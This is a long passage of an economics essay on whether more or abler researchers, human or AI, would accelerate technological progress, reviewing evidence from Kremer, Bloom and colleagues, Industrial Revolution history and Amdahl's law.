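In a 1993 paper, the economist Michael Kremer tested the effect of population size on technological progress over the past million years. He assumed that each person has the same chance of having a useful idea, and that everyone can then use it. He argued that until about 1800, better technology mostly allowed more people to survive and left the average person no richer. If so, the population's growth rate before then roughly measures technological progress, and it should be proportional to the size of the population.

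The data fit fairly well. Around 10,000 BC the world had perhaps four million people, and the population was growing by less than 0.01 per cent a year. In the 1960s it was more than three billion and growing by about 2 per cent a year. But the early figures are little better than guesses. The direction of causation is also unclear, because anything that improved technology, including better institutions, would have increased the population too.

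Kremer's comparison of isolated regions avoids part of this problem. At the end of the ice age, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. People in all five used similar stone-age technology, and the larger regions had room for more people. Kremer estimates that by 1500 the Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.4 and mainland Australia 0.03. The Old World also had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas and then Australia. The people of Flinders Island died out a few thousand years after the sea cut them off.

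Kremer's theory predicts this ranking, but there are only five cases, and the regions differed in more than size. The Old World had wheat, rice, horses and cattle, while much of Australia is desert. The comparison is reasonable evidence that isolation and small populations slow technology down, but we can't use it to estimate an elasticity.

Tasmania is the most disputed case. It had about 4,000 people when Europeans arrived, and they used a simpler set of tools than people on the Australian mainland. Their ancestors had made bone tools and eaten fish, but both disappear from the archaeological record between about 4,000 and 3,000 years ago. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that the population was too small to maintain its skills. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few turn out better by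 luck or experiment, and a large group produces more of these. If *N* people copy a skill, the average level changes in each generation by

*b*(0.577 + ln *N*) − *a*,

where *a* is the typical loss in copying and *b* measures how much copies vary. Skills improve only if the group is large enough to make this positive. If *a* is eight times *b*, the minimum is about 1,700 people. For a harder skill, with *a* nine times *b*, it is about 4,600, so a population of 4,000 would keep the easier skill and gradually lose the harder one.

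In this model, each additional person adds less as the population grows. Going from 4,000 people to 8,000 adds the same improvement per generation as going from 4 million to 8 million. Learners who lose less in copying could have the same effect as doubling the population.

Critics doubt that the Tasmanians lost anything they still needed. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that hunter-gatherers' tools depend mainly on how risky their food supply is. Bone points may have been for sewing warm clothes, which mattered less after the ice age, and hunting seals may have been a better use of time than fishing. Krist Vaesen and colleagues concluded in 2016 that neither archaeology nor studies of recent societies support a general link between population size and complex technology. Henrich and others replied that the model concerns how many people share information, which may differ from the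 population of one island. The Tasmanian case can't settle the question because we can't observe the same island with a larger population.

Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd's comparison of traditional fishing tools in ten Pacific societies gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. A population 250 times as large had about 5.5 times as many kinds, which implies an elasticity of roughly 0.3. Islands in frequent contact with others tended to have more kinds of tool than their populations alone would predict. But Mark Collard and colleagues found no link between population and tools among hunter-gatherers, whose tools depended more on their environment.

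Laboratory results conflict too. Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of two to sixteen people design arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game, and the larger groups improved designs more often and forgot fewer of them. Nicolas Fay and colleagues had 543 people make paper planes, which flew further over successive rounds if each person saw one earlier plane, but not if they saw two or four. The researchers suspect that people struggled to compare several designs and copy the best, which would limit the benefit of the extra variation that more minds produce.

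### A formula for the cost of the next discovery

In Kremer's basic theory, twice as many people produce twice the rate of progress. Twentieth-century research contradicts this, because the number of researchers rose enormously while productivity growth did not. The economist Charles Jones proposed a more flexible research production function in 1995:

new knowledge per year = *δ* × *S*^*λ* × *A*^*φ*

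Here *S* is the number of researchers, *A* is the existing stock of knowledge and *δ* is a constant.

The exponent *λ* (lambda) is the elasticity of discovery with respect to the number of people working at the same time. If *λ* is one, doubling the number of researchers doubles the discoveries made in a year. If it is one half, the same doubling yields only 41 per cent more discoveries, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work or queue for the same equipment. Economists call this "stepping on toes". Kremer considered that *λ* might exceed one if researchers help each other enough.

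The exponent *φ* (phi) describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If *φ* is above zero, earlier knowledge makes discovery easier, as a microscope helps a biologist. If it is below zero, discovery gets harder because people have already made the easy discoveries, which Jones compares to fishing out a pond. If *φ* equals one, a fixed number of researchers can keep knowledge growing by the same percentage forever. If it is lower than one, percentage growth slows unless the number of researchers keeps rising. When research effort grows at a steady rate *g*, knowledge eventually grows at a rate of *λg*/(1 − *φ*).

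In *What if we could automate invention?*, Clancy supposes that each technological step takes twice as many inventor-years as the one before, and that the number of inventors doubles every century. Civilisation then advances one step per century. If the number of inventors stopped growing, each step would take twice as long as the last.

Suppose that research effort grows by 4.5 per cent a year and productivity by 1.5 per cent, roughly as they have in the United States. From these rates we can infer only that *λ* is a third of (1 − *φ*). Many pairs of values satisfy this, and their implications differ greatly. The table shows the effects of a sudden, permanent tenfold increase in research effort for two such pairs.

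| | *λ* = 1, *φ* = −2 | *λ* = 0.25, *φ* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up factor at first | 10 | 1.8 |
| Average speed-up factor over the first 20 years | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Eventual lead over the old path | 51 years | 51 years |

In both cases the speed-up fades as problems get harder. Productivity ends up growing at its old rate but 51 years ahead of schedule, which is how long research effort would have taken to grow tenfold anyway. We can therefore infer from a steady historical trend how far ahead more researchers would eventually put us, but not how quickly they would do it, which depends on *λ*.

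### What steady progress has cost

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017; revised and published in a leading economics journal in 2020), contains the best-known measurements of the rising research effort needed for technological progress. They divided each technology's percentage growth, or another measure of its progress, by the research effort behind it. For most fields, they measured effort as research spending divided by the average pay of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

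| Field | Period | Research effort multiplied by | Research productivity divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | 1930s–2000s | 23 | 41 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18 | 18 |
| Maize seed | 1969–2009 | 23 | 52 |
| Wheat seed | 1969–2009 | 6 | 12 |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9 | 5 |
| Breast cancer (clinical trials) | 1975–2006 | 16 | 23 |

For the whole economy, research productivity fell 41-fold, halving about every 13 years. Most of that fall comes from the increase in research, and less than a factor of two comes from slower productivity growth. The estimates depend on what counts as research. Counting chip research as narrowly as possible reduces the fall from 18-fold to eightfold, and research productivity for cotton rises slightly when the count includes work on pesticides and other crop protection. Research productivity in a field can also rise before it falls,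 as it did in cancer research, where it rose until the mid-1980s. Between 1985 and 2006, the years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published cancer trial dropped from more than eight to just over one.

These results depend heavily on measuring progress in percentages. Bloom and colleagues admit that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. American productivity roughly tripled over the period, so counting equal absolute gains would shrink the 41-fold fall to about 14-fold. For chips, counting absolute gains reverses the result. A doubling in 2014 added millions of times as many transistors as a doubling in 1971, so transistors added per researcher rose more than a hundred-thousandfold. Percentages are probably the better measure of economic value, because a few thousand extra transistors made a great difference in 1971 and almost none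 in 2014. But needing more researchers for each doubling doesn't necessarily mean that researchers have become worse at their jobs, because each doubling adds more transistors than the last.

Research productivity can fall steeply even when extra research brings a lot of progress. Bloom and colleagues calculate the percentage by which research productivity falls for each one per cent of technological improvement, which equals 1 − *φ* if *λ* is one. The figure is 3.4 for the American economy but only 0.2 for chips. Research productivity fell quickly in chips because firms added so many researchers and the technology advanced so far. In a 2019 online appendix, Bloom and colleagues tried two other ways of adjusting for pay, which lowered the figure for the whole economy to about 2.5.

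In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) uses this evidence to argue that AI systems improving themselves would soon run short of easy improvements. He adds that American regulators approved over forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Crawford, in *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"*, replies that ideas have been getting harder to find since the Stone Age, yet progress accelerated because there were ever more researchers with better tools. The historical trend supports Thorstad's claim that growth would slow if research ability stayed fixed. How much a large increase in ability would speed up a field depends instead on *λ*.

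### The burden of knowledge

One reason for rising costs is that researchers have more to learn before they contribute anything new. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, called this the burden of knowledge in a 2009 paper. He found that the age at which American inventors received their first patent was rising by about 0.6 years per decade. Average team size was growing by about 17 per cent per decade, and inventors were becoming less likely to switch fields. In a separate study, he found that the average age at which Nobel Prize winners and great inventors did their best-known work rose by about six years over the twentieth century.

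These trends fit the theory but may have other causes. Cheap communication makes large teams easier to run, and expensive equipment makes them necessary. Universities may also have lengthened training for reasons unrelated to what students need to know. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) notes that Jones did not link his data on age and team size to economic growth.

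If the burden is real, a more capable inventor might avoid much of it. Someone who could learn a field in a month, or hold five specialities in mind at once, would need neither decades of training nor a large team. Crawford expects AI researchers to have this advantage, since their developers could copy a trained system instead of teaching each one from scratch. Each extra human researcher has to go through the same years of training. The human data would therefore overstate how hard discovery would be for the more capable inventor.

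### Have papers and patents become less disruptive?

In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk analyzed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents to find out whether new work was replacing older ideas or building on them. A paper has probably replaced its sources if later papers cite it without citing them, and has probably added to them if later papers cite both.

The researchers' index takes the number of later papers that cite the new paper but not its sources, subtracts the number that cite both, and divides by the number that cite either or both. Suppose six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite it along with its sources, and four cite only the sources. The score is (6 − 2)/12, or about 0.33. Scores can range from −1 to 1. The average for papers fell by more than 90 per cent between 1945 and 2010. The average for patents fell by about 80 to 90 per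 cent between 1980 and 2010, depending on the field.

Critics attribute much of the decline to the data. Alexander Petersen and colleagues pointed out that reference lists have grown longer, so a later paper is more likely to cite both a new paper and its sources, whatever the new paper contributed. Vincent Holst and colleagues found that many older papers appear in the database with no references at all. For such a paper, the database lists no sources that later papers could also cite, so it gets the maximum score if anyone cites it. When they removed these records, most of the decline disappeared. Jeffrey Macher and colleagues found a similar error in the patent data, which left out citations to patents from before 1976. Correcting it made the decline much smaller. Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a decline remains after they adjust for missing references.

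The size of the decline is therefore uncertain. The original study also found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed roughly constant while the total grew enormously. This result bears more directly on whether extra researchers speed up progress, and it resembles the pattern in Bloom and colleagues' data, where far more effort produced roughly the same rate of progress. But it relies on the same index, so errors in the older records could have hidden a rise.

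### Are ideas scarcer, or only less profitable?

Bloom and colleagues infer the number of ideas from their effects. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* illustrates the weakness of this approach with farming. If researchers kept developing better seeds but farmers were slow to buy them, crop yields would stagnate and research would look unproductive.

Fort and colleagues separated the two steps by linking American firms' research spending to their patents, and their patents to their growth. Between 1977 and 2016, patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose by about half. Breakthrough patents per dollar surged around the personal-computer boom, then dropped, but ended above their starting level. The researchers found that patents per dollar fell only among publicly listed firms, which many earlier studies relied on. They also found that growth in a firm's patents predicted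 growth in its sales per worker at least as well in the 2010s as in the 1970s. Other factors, common to all firms, held growth back after about 2002.

These results seriously challenge the claim that ideas themselves have become scarce, but they depend on patents being comparable over time. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 to 12 per cent, and firms in software, telecommunications and data processing produced 37 per cent of them by the 2010s. Kelly and colleagues had warned that their index may overrate this kind of patent. When Fort and colleagues held research spending constant, the number of ordinary patents per firm declined over time, but most of their other measures did not.

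In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) studied American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 without relying on patents. They found that the revenue a firm gained from an extra dollar's worth of research had roughly doubled since the 1970s. They also point out that firms kept increasing their research budgets, which would be odd if research were becoming 8 to 10 per cent less productive every year.

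Their explanation is that innovations now become obsolete sooner. VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program for personal computers, appeared in 1979 and soon had more than 18 rivals. Lotus replaced it as market leader after 1983. Research that displaces a rival's product can be very profitable for the winner even if much of the revenue comes from the loser, so a higher return for each firm need not mean faster progress overall.

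If the main obstacle now lies between invention and growth, more thinking in laboratories would increase invention but raise growth much less. The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank where Goldschlag works, draws this contrast for AI. If Bloom and colleagues are right, the economy needs many more able researchers, but if Fort and colleagues are right, something else is limiting growth.

### Scarce thought or diminishing returns

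Even if research productivity has fallen as far as Bloom and colleagues estimate, there are two possible explanations. Problems may have become harder and now require more thought, while extra thought remains as useful as ever. In the formula, *λ* is then close to one and *φ* is very low. Alternatively, *λ* may be low because adding thought brings steeply diminishing returns, as researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for the same experiments. As the earlier example shows, both can produce the same steady trend, but a tenfold increase in research would at first speed up progress tenfold in the first case and less than twofold in the second.

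To tell them apart, we would need sudden changes in the number of researchers that were unrelated to how promising their fields were. The higher *λ* is, the more such a change should immediately affect the rate of discovery. Waldinger's comparison of the Nazi dismissals with Allied bombing used changes of this kind, but nobody knows whether people are still the scarcer input in fields that depend on particle accelerators or clinical trials.

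Economists have not agreed on a value for *λ*. Bloom and colleagues assume it is one and check their results with three quarters. They expect a sudden doubling of research to produce more duplication than a gradual one, so *λ* may be lower for rapid increases. In protein research, only about 5 per cent of projects were in a race. If that is typical, exact duplication can't lower *λ* much in most fields. Any large reduction would have to come from other kinds of crowding, such as several teams testing similar drugs or many people waiting for one instrument.

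The most relevant recent figures come from Fort and colleagues, who compared each firm with itself over time. They found that the elasticity of patents with respect to accumulated research spending rose from 0.26 in the late 1970s to 0.48 in the 2010s. At the later value, a firm that doubles its accumulated research spending gets about 40 per cent more patents. The steep diminishing returns favour the second explanation, but the rise over time is hard to reconcile with a growing shortage of other inputs. The figures are not a direct estimate of *λ*, because firms may spend more on research when they already have good ideas. They also leave out any help or harm to other firms' research.

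Research spending pays for instruments, materials and trials as well as researchers' thinking. Bloom and colleagues convert all of it into an equivalent number of researchers, so their 18-fold increase for chips includes spending on increasingly expensive equipment. Fort and colleagues cite recent work proposing that researchers and equipment are complements, meaning that each is worth less without the other. If so, the elasticity for thinking alone is probably below 0.48, because a firm that doubled its thinking without buying anything else would lack the equipment to test its extra ideas.

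Separate records of spending on salaries, equipment and experiments would help show whether equipment is becoming the scarce input. If it is, and nothing can easily replace it, its share of research budgets should rise. But these records would still reflect the returns to adding human researchers, which may understate the value of one mind that needs no team.

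## Separating ability from knowledge and institutions

We can rarely separate the effect of thought from the effect of its surrounding conditions in modern research records, because the number of researchers, their equipment and their shared knowledge have all grown together. The Industrial Revolution is a better comparison. From about 1760, British industry took up steam power, machine spinning and cheap iron, and within a few generations technology was advancing much faster. Britons' inborn ability can hardly have changed much in that time, so something else must have caused most of the acceleration.

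### The size and speed of the change

Clark (2014), in *The Industrial Revolution*, reports that annual efficiency growth in the English economy rose from close to zero to close to 1 per cent, apparently within 50 years of 1800. If "close to zero" means 0.05 to 0.1 per cent, growth became 10 to 20 times faster.

*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) finds a more gradual change. It starts from the fact that in a farming economy with a fixed amount of land, a larger population means lower wages. Between 1300 and 1450, plague halved the English population and wages rose. By 1630 both were almost back to their 1300 levels, so productivity can't have grown much in between. After that, wages were higher than the size of the population would predict. The paper estimates that productivity did not grow at all before 1600, then grew by about 2 per cent a decade until 1800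 and 5 per cent a decade from 1810 to 1860. On these figures, the Industrial Revolution made growth only two and a half times as fast, two centuries after growth had begun.

Inborn ability explains little of either version. If it had risen as fast as it recently fell in Iceland, by Kong and colleagues' higher estimate, the gain would have been 1.5 IQ points in 50 years. On the Finnish model, that would mean only 6 per cent more inventors. The same rate over the 250 years after 1600 would mean about a third more. Some economic historians have suggested that richer English families had more surviving children for centuries and passed on habits such as patience, through upbringing or perhaps genes. But this would also have been gradual, and it concerns temperament more than inventive ability.

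The remaining candidates are what people knew, what skills they had learned, which inventions paid, and how inventors worked together.

### Knowing why and knowing how

The economic historian Joel Mokyr divides useful knowledge into two kinds. Propositional knowledge is about how nature works, from simple facts to scientific laws. Prescriptive knowledge is instructions for doing things, such as smelting iron or navigating a ship. People can find a working method by trial and error without knowing why it works, but then they have little idea how to adapt it or which changes are hopeless. In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), Mokyr argues that waves of invention before the eighteenth century died out for lack of this understanding. He claims that during that century each kind of knowledge began to make the other more productive.

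*Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (Koschnick, 2026) uses water wheels as one of its examples. Theorists' predictions about the best design were usually wrong, because nobody yet had a full theory of moving water. But the predictions gave engineers such as Smeaton specific questions to test on working models, and their measurements helped correct the theory. Traditional wheels were about 30 to 40 per cent efficient, and the improved designs reached 60 to 80 per cent. Earlier theories had often misled engineers. For example, people who believed that nature abhors a vacuum expected a suction pump to raise water to any height, but such pumps fail above about 10 metres.

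Koschnick tested Mokyr's claim on about 300,000 titles of English publications and short patent descriptions from 1600 to 1800. Titles then averaged 55 words and served as summaries. His propositional group covers works on applied physics, astronomy, mathematics and chemistry, along with encyclopedias. His prescriptive group covers technical works, navigation, scientific instruments and patents. The two groups contain about 11,000 titles.

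The test has three steps:

1. A language model trained mostly on early modern English converts each title into a list of numbers, so that titles with similar meanings get similar numbers. A model trained on modern text might not recognise that a "fire engine" was a steam engine.
2. Each title gets two scores. Its innovation score works much like Kelly and colleagues' patent index, comparing it with earlier work in its field and with the next 20 years of work. Its borrowing score is high if it is closer to recent work in the other kind of knowledge than the most similar earlier titles in its own field were.
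3. Koschnick compares titles in the same field and year to see whether those that borrowed more were also more innovative.

Before 1720, technical titles that borrowed more from theory were less innovative than others. Some described ideas that were never economical, such as melting metal with a burning glass. Before 1740, theoretical titles that borrowed more from practice were no more innovative than others. From 1740, titles of both kinds that borrowed more were more innovative. In 1760–79, doubling the borrowing score was associated with an innovation score 10.6 per cent higher for technical titles and 8.3 per cent higher for theoretical ones. Patents followed a similar pattern, although Koschnick found no significant effect in textiles, the most famous industry of the period.

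Changing fashions in prose probably don't explain the result. Koschnick repeated the test with borrowing from 44 other subjects, including poetry and law, and none had as strong a link with innovation in 1760–79. The pattern also survived when he had another language model rewrite every title in a plain style. But the innovation score is very noisy. For patents from 1720 to 1799, its correlation with later citations was only 0.02. He also stresses that these are associations. Ability could account for part of them, since an abler author might read more widely and write more original books. Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's leading scientific society, did borrow more than other authors.

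Even if the associations are causal, the feedback was weak. Doubling one side would raise innovation on the other by about 10 per cent, and if that gain fed back at the rate estimated for the reverse direction, the first side would gain only about 1 per cent more. In Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile, a reaction this weak dies out. This calculation is rough, because the study compares titles from the same year and can't detect a change that made all of them more innovative. The timing also fits Mokyr's account poorly, because on Bouscasse and colleagues' figures, productivity had been growing for well over a century before the feedback turned positive.

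### A small skilled elite

New knowledge affects production only if somebody understands it well enough to use it. In *Human Capital and Industrialization*, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2014) looked for such people in eighteenth-century France. Using one publisher's list of where a late-1770s edition of the *Encyclopédie*, a reference work on science and the crafts, had sold, they matched 7,081 subscriptions to 193 cities. They then used subscriptions per inhabitant to estimate the size of each city's scientific elite.

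Cities with many subscribers grew faster between 1750 and 1850, when French industry was developing. A city at the 75th percentile of those with any subscribers grew about 35 per cent larger than a comparable city with none. Between 1700 and 1750, subscriber density had no measurable link with growth. Literacy, which reflects the skills of ordinary workers, did not predict city growth during industrialisation, although more literate regions were richer. Total book sales did not predict growth either, so the subscriptions apparently measure something more specific than a taste for reading.

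A survey of about 14,000 French firms from 1839–47 points to a likely mechanism. Firms in areas with many subscribers were more productive in industries where British patents indicated rapid innovation, but not in older industries.

Subscribers also tended to have money, and their money may have helped their cities as much as their knowledge did. Squicciarini and Voigtländer answer that the number of noble families, a rough measure of wealth, predicted growth only where there were also many subscribers. They also don't think the *Encyclopédie* created these elites, since cities with scientific societies before 1750 later had far more subscribers. The people best able to use new techniques seem to have lived in much the same places all along, but to have affected growth only once there were new techniques to use. Much of what they did was adopt technology others had invented, so the study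 is better evidence about diffusion than about invention.

*The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution* (Meisenzahl and Mokyr, 2012) covers the careers of 759 British engineers, mechanics and other technicians born between 1660 and 1830. Most made small improvements to other people's inventions, or built and maintained the machines. Two-thirds of those whose training is known had served an apprenticeship, where they could pick up tacit knowledge. A quarter had attended university. More than 40 per cent never took out a patent.

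Meisenzahl and Mokyr argue that Britain's advantage lay more in its skilled mechanics than in its famous inventors. Watt wrote in 1765 that his "principal hindrance in erecting engines is always smith-work". Several important inventions, including food canning and a continuous paper-making machine, came from the Continent but were first applied in Britain. Continental manufacturers recruited British mechanics, even though British law prohibited them from emigrating until 1824. If inventors had been the scarce input, we would expect the country with the best inventors to have industrialised first, wherever the skilled mechanics were.

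The sample can't prove this, because it covers only people successful enough to leave a record, and there is no matching French sample. Neither study measured ability. A good engineer in 1780 had probably been a clever boy, but he had also spent years learning from a master, and nobody can now tell how much of his skill came from talent and how much from training.

### Wages and coal

The economic historian Robert Allen explains British invention mainly by demand. In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), he argues that British wages were unusually high and British coal unusually cheap, so it paid to invent machines that replaced workers and burned fuel. He calculated that a spinning jenny, which let one worker spin many threads at once, would have earned its buyer about 38 per cent a year in England but only 2.5 per cent in France. On this view, the French could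 have invented the jenny but had little financial reason to do so.

Other historians dispute how high wages were. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider, for example, found that English hand spinners earned very little, which would make the jenny less profitable than Allen thought. *The Last Crusade*, an essay about the dispute, reports Mokyr's objection that only 3.7 per cent of British patentees gave saving labour as their aim. The true share may be higher, because workers sometimes attacked labour-saving machines, so inventors had good reason not to state that aim.

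Meisenzahl and Mokyr's more basic objection is that high wages may explain why inventors tried to save labour, but not why useful knowledge was growing. Water power also improved greatly in the eighteenth century, so people could save energy without coal. They think Britain would have had an industrial revolution even without coal, though a somewhat different one.

Steam engines in Cornwall suggest how prices and ability interact. Cornish mines had to bring in coal by sea from Wales, so the Newcomen engine suited them badly because it burned so much. Engineers measured an engine's "duty", the pounds of water it could raise one foot with a bushel of coal. According to Nuvolari's *Collective Inventions*, the best Newcomen engines managed 7 to 10 million, and Watt's eventually reached 26 million. An engine that burns a third as much coal for the same work costs no more to fuel when coal is three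 times as expensive. Boulton and Watt installed 49 pumping engines in Cornwall between 1777 and 1801. Allen may well be right that cheap coal decided where steam power began, but better design then made it profitable in places where coal was expensive.

### Sharing designs

Cornwall is also a good place to study institutions, because the rules changed several times while the engineers stayed much the same. Watt's patent lasted from 1769 to 1800, and he interpreted it so broadly that hardly anyone could improve on Newcomen's engine without infringing the patent. Jonathan Hornblower patented a two-cylinder engine in 1781, but Boulton and Watt obstructed his attempts to develop it. They charged mine owners a third of their fuel savings and successfully sued rival engine builders.

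When the patent expired, mine owners enjoyed the savings and engines received little attention for a decade, so progress did not immediately resume. In 1811 a group of mine managers decided to publish a monthly report on each engine's performance, which became known as *Lean's Engine Reporter*. Engineers could now compare designs and see, for example, that duty increased with cylinder width up to about 80 inches and then fell. Between 1821 and 1844, average duty rose from 28 million to more than 50 million, and the best engines exceeded 100 million.

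Allen had earlier called this "collective invention", after finding similar behaviour among ironmakers in Cleveland, in north-east England. Between 1850 and 1875 they told each other how their blast furnaces performed and used the results to design new ones. Furnaces grew from 50 to 80 feet tall, and the temperature of the air blown into them, in degrees Fahrenheit, more than doubled. Cleveland's share of British iron production rose from 9 per cent in 1854 to 30 per cent in 1873.

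Cornish engineers can't have become much more able between 1805 and 1815, so ability does not explain why progress resumed. But publication may not be the only cause. Richard Trevithick and Arthur Woolf introduced high-pressure engines at about the same time, and Trevithick left his main design unpatented. Nuvolari also warns that competition may have tempted some engineers to exaggerate their results. Cornwall was also unusually well suited to sharing results. Investors often owned shares in several mines, so they gained when engines improved across the district. Engineers worked from job to job and could use good results to attract new clients. People suggested similar reports for textile districts, but with little success.

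### The industrial research laboratory

In the United States, the main change was in how inventors worked together. In 1885 the head of American Bell's patent department wrote that employing professional inventors would never pay. German dye companies had already set up laboratories staffed by trained chemists. American firms began to copy them around 1900, but did so on a large scale only after the First World War, during which a British blockade had cut off German chemicals.

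*Inventing Modern Invention* (Hartog, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues, 2024) traces how American invention changed, using 1.6 million patents linked to census records and surveys of laboratories. In the early 1920s, teams and engineers rapidly began to replace the craftsmen who had dominated invention. Before then, inventors who collaborated were often relatives. Firms and their laboratories account for almost all the growth in teamwork between 1920 and 1945. Laboratories also produced a disproportionate share of the patents that combined technologies in radically new ways, especially when a team did the work.

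The change took only a few years, far too short a time for inborn ability to rise. But better-trained people were also becoming more common. The share of young Americans who went on to higher education doubled from 8 to 16 per cent between 1920 and 1940. Laboratories could also choose whom to hire, so their patents might have been more original even if the organisation added nothing. The researchers don't claim to have isolated the organisation's effect, and novel patents are not a direct measure of how fast technology improved.

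They also found that women and immigrants played a much smaller part in the new system than in the old one, which makes a simple explanation based on ability harder to believe. Laboratories apparently made some able people more productive while excluding others. Neither change would have shown up in a count of able people in the population.

### Song China

China under the Song dynasty (960–1279) is the best-known case of an early lead that did not turn into sustained acceleration. Song craftsmen developed movable type, sailors navigated by compass, and armies used gunpowder weapons. The historian Robert Hartwell estimated from tax records that China produced about 125,000 tons of iron in 1078, far more than Britain did in the mid-eighteenth century, though other historians consider his figure too high. In 1313, soon after the dynasty fell, the official Wang Zhen described a water-powered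 machine that spun hemp on 32 spindles at once, but the machine later fell out of use.

A shortage of ability can't easily explain this, since the same society had produced the early inventions. The explanations historians prefer resemble those for Britain. Mark Elvin argued in 1973 that as China's population grew, labour became so cheap and materials so scarce that machines were no longer profitable. The economist Justin Yifu Lin argued in 1995 that early technology came mainly from chance discoveries by farmers and craftsmen, which gave a large population an advantage. Later technology, he argued, depended on mathematics and planned experiments, but the Chinese civil-service examinations rewarded ambitious young men for mastering the Confucian classics instead.

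War is another possible explanation. In the 1090s the official Su Song completed a water-driven astronomical clock about 12 metres tall. Invaders from the north captured the capital in 1127 and carried the clock away. Although Su Song had left an illustrated description, the Song court failed to build another. China is a single case with several plausible causes, and historians can't rerun it without the invasions or the examinations. It is good evidence that able inventors and many inventions are not enough for sustained acceleration, but we can't tell from it which missing condition mattered most.

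### Why a constant input can still matter

As with Ogburn's argument, explaining the acceleration by other changes doesn't show what more ability would have done. Suppose, for example, that progress depends on ability, which stays at 100 units throughout, and on "conditions" (knowledge, training, markets and institutions), which improve greatly. The table gives three ways in which better conditions could have made progress ten times as fast.

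| How the inputs combine | Conditions | Rate of progress | Effect of doubling ability before | Effect of doubling ability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of ability × conditions | 1 to 100 | 10 to 100 | 41% faster | 41% faster |
| Whichever input is smaller | 5 to 50 | 5 to 50 | None | None |
| Whichever input is smaller | 10 to 400 | 10 to 100 | None | Twice as fast |

In all three cases, better conditions cause all of the acceleration, but the elasticity of progress with respect to ability differs. It is one half in the first case and zero in the second. In the third it rises from zero to one, because conditions improve until ability becomes the bottleneck. A historian who knew only that ability had stayed constant while progress became ten times as fast could not tell which case applied.

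To choose between these cases, we need to observe places that differed in ability but had similar conditions, both before and after those conditions improved. The French cities come closest. Their elites had no measurable link with growth before 1750 but a strong one afterwards, which looks most like the third case. However, subscriptions reflect education and money as well as ability, and city growth is an indirect measure of technology. Still, the pattern suggests that the value of able people can rise as knowledge and institutions improve. If so, evidence from earlier eras would understate what a far more capable inventor could do in a modern economy.

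People also created many of the conditions that the example treats as outside inventors' control. *Lean's Engine Reporter* required only regular measurements and a printer, not new science or materials. A more capable person could have proposed it in 1780, but Boulton and Watt would still have controlled the patent, and the mine owners would still have had to agree to publish their figures.

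## Finding which steps of research cannot be shortened by thinking

Timing the steps of a single research project is a more direct test than comparing eras or countries, because those comparisons can't show how much of an inventor's time went on thought. A far more capable inventor could finish much sooner if thinking takes up most of the project, but would save little time if most of it is spent building equipment and waiting for results.

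### Timing the steps

The time in a project is divided among thinking, building, observing and waiting. Thinking includes reading, calculating, designing and interpreting. Building means making apparatus, materials and prototypes. Observing is the time an experiment needs to run. Waiting is the time when the project is stopped until a delivery, a permit, money or somebody's decision arrives.

Adding up the hours can mislead, because some activities overlap. Suppose a team tests a new battery material. They design the test in three months and build the cells in four, while two colleagues spend three months writing software to analyse the results. The cells then charge and discharge for twelve months, and the team interprets the data in one. The project takes 20 months and involves 23 months of activity, seven of them thinking. But writing the software instantly would not shorten the project,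 because the cells would still be unfinished. Only the four months of design and interpretation are on the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, so thinking accounts for 20 per cent of the project's length.

The next question is which steps on that chain would go faster with more people or money. Extra technicians might build the cells in two months. Hiring more people cannot shorten the twelve months of charging, so those months are serial time, meaning time taken by steps that must follow one another and that extra workers cannot shorten.

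Some of the waiting in research is time other people spend thinking. A grant committee that takes six months to decide may spend two hours on each proposal. If the committee became more capable too, much of that wait could disappear, so how much research speeds up depends on whether one inventor improves or everybody does.

### How much faster thinking can help

Suppose thinking takes a share *f* of the time on the longest chain and becomes *k* times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. A project that used to take one year now takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/*k* years, so the speed-up factor is

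1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that the part of a program that must run in sequence limits the gain from adding processors. The table applies the law to a laboratory project in which thinking takes 40 per cent of the time, and to work such as pure mathematics, where it might take 95 per cent.

| How much faster thinking becomes | Speed-up factor if *f* = 0.4 | Speed-up factor if *f* = 0.95 |
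|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.56 | 6.9 |
| 100 times | 1.66 | 16.8 |
| 1,000 times | 1.67 | 19.6 |
| Without limit | 1.67 | 20 |

In the laboratory, thinking ten times as fast brings nearly all the possible benefit. In mathematics, the estimated limit on the speedup is very sensitive to errors in *f*. If thinking takes 98 per cent of the time instead of 95, the limit rises from 20 to 50. The same error of three percentage points in the laboratory would raise its limit only from 1.67 to 1.75.

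The formula assumes that a better thinker needs as many experiments as anyone else, and that each experiment takes as long. The best-known dispute about intelligence and research is largely about these two assumptions.

### Kelly's argument against "thinkism"

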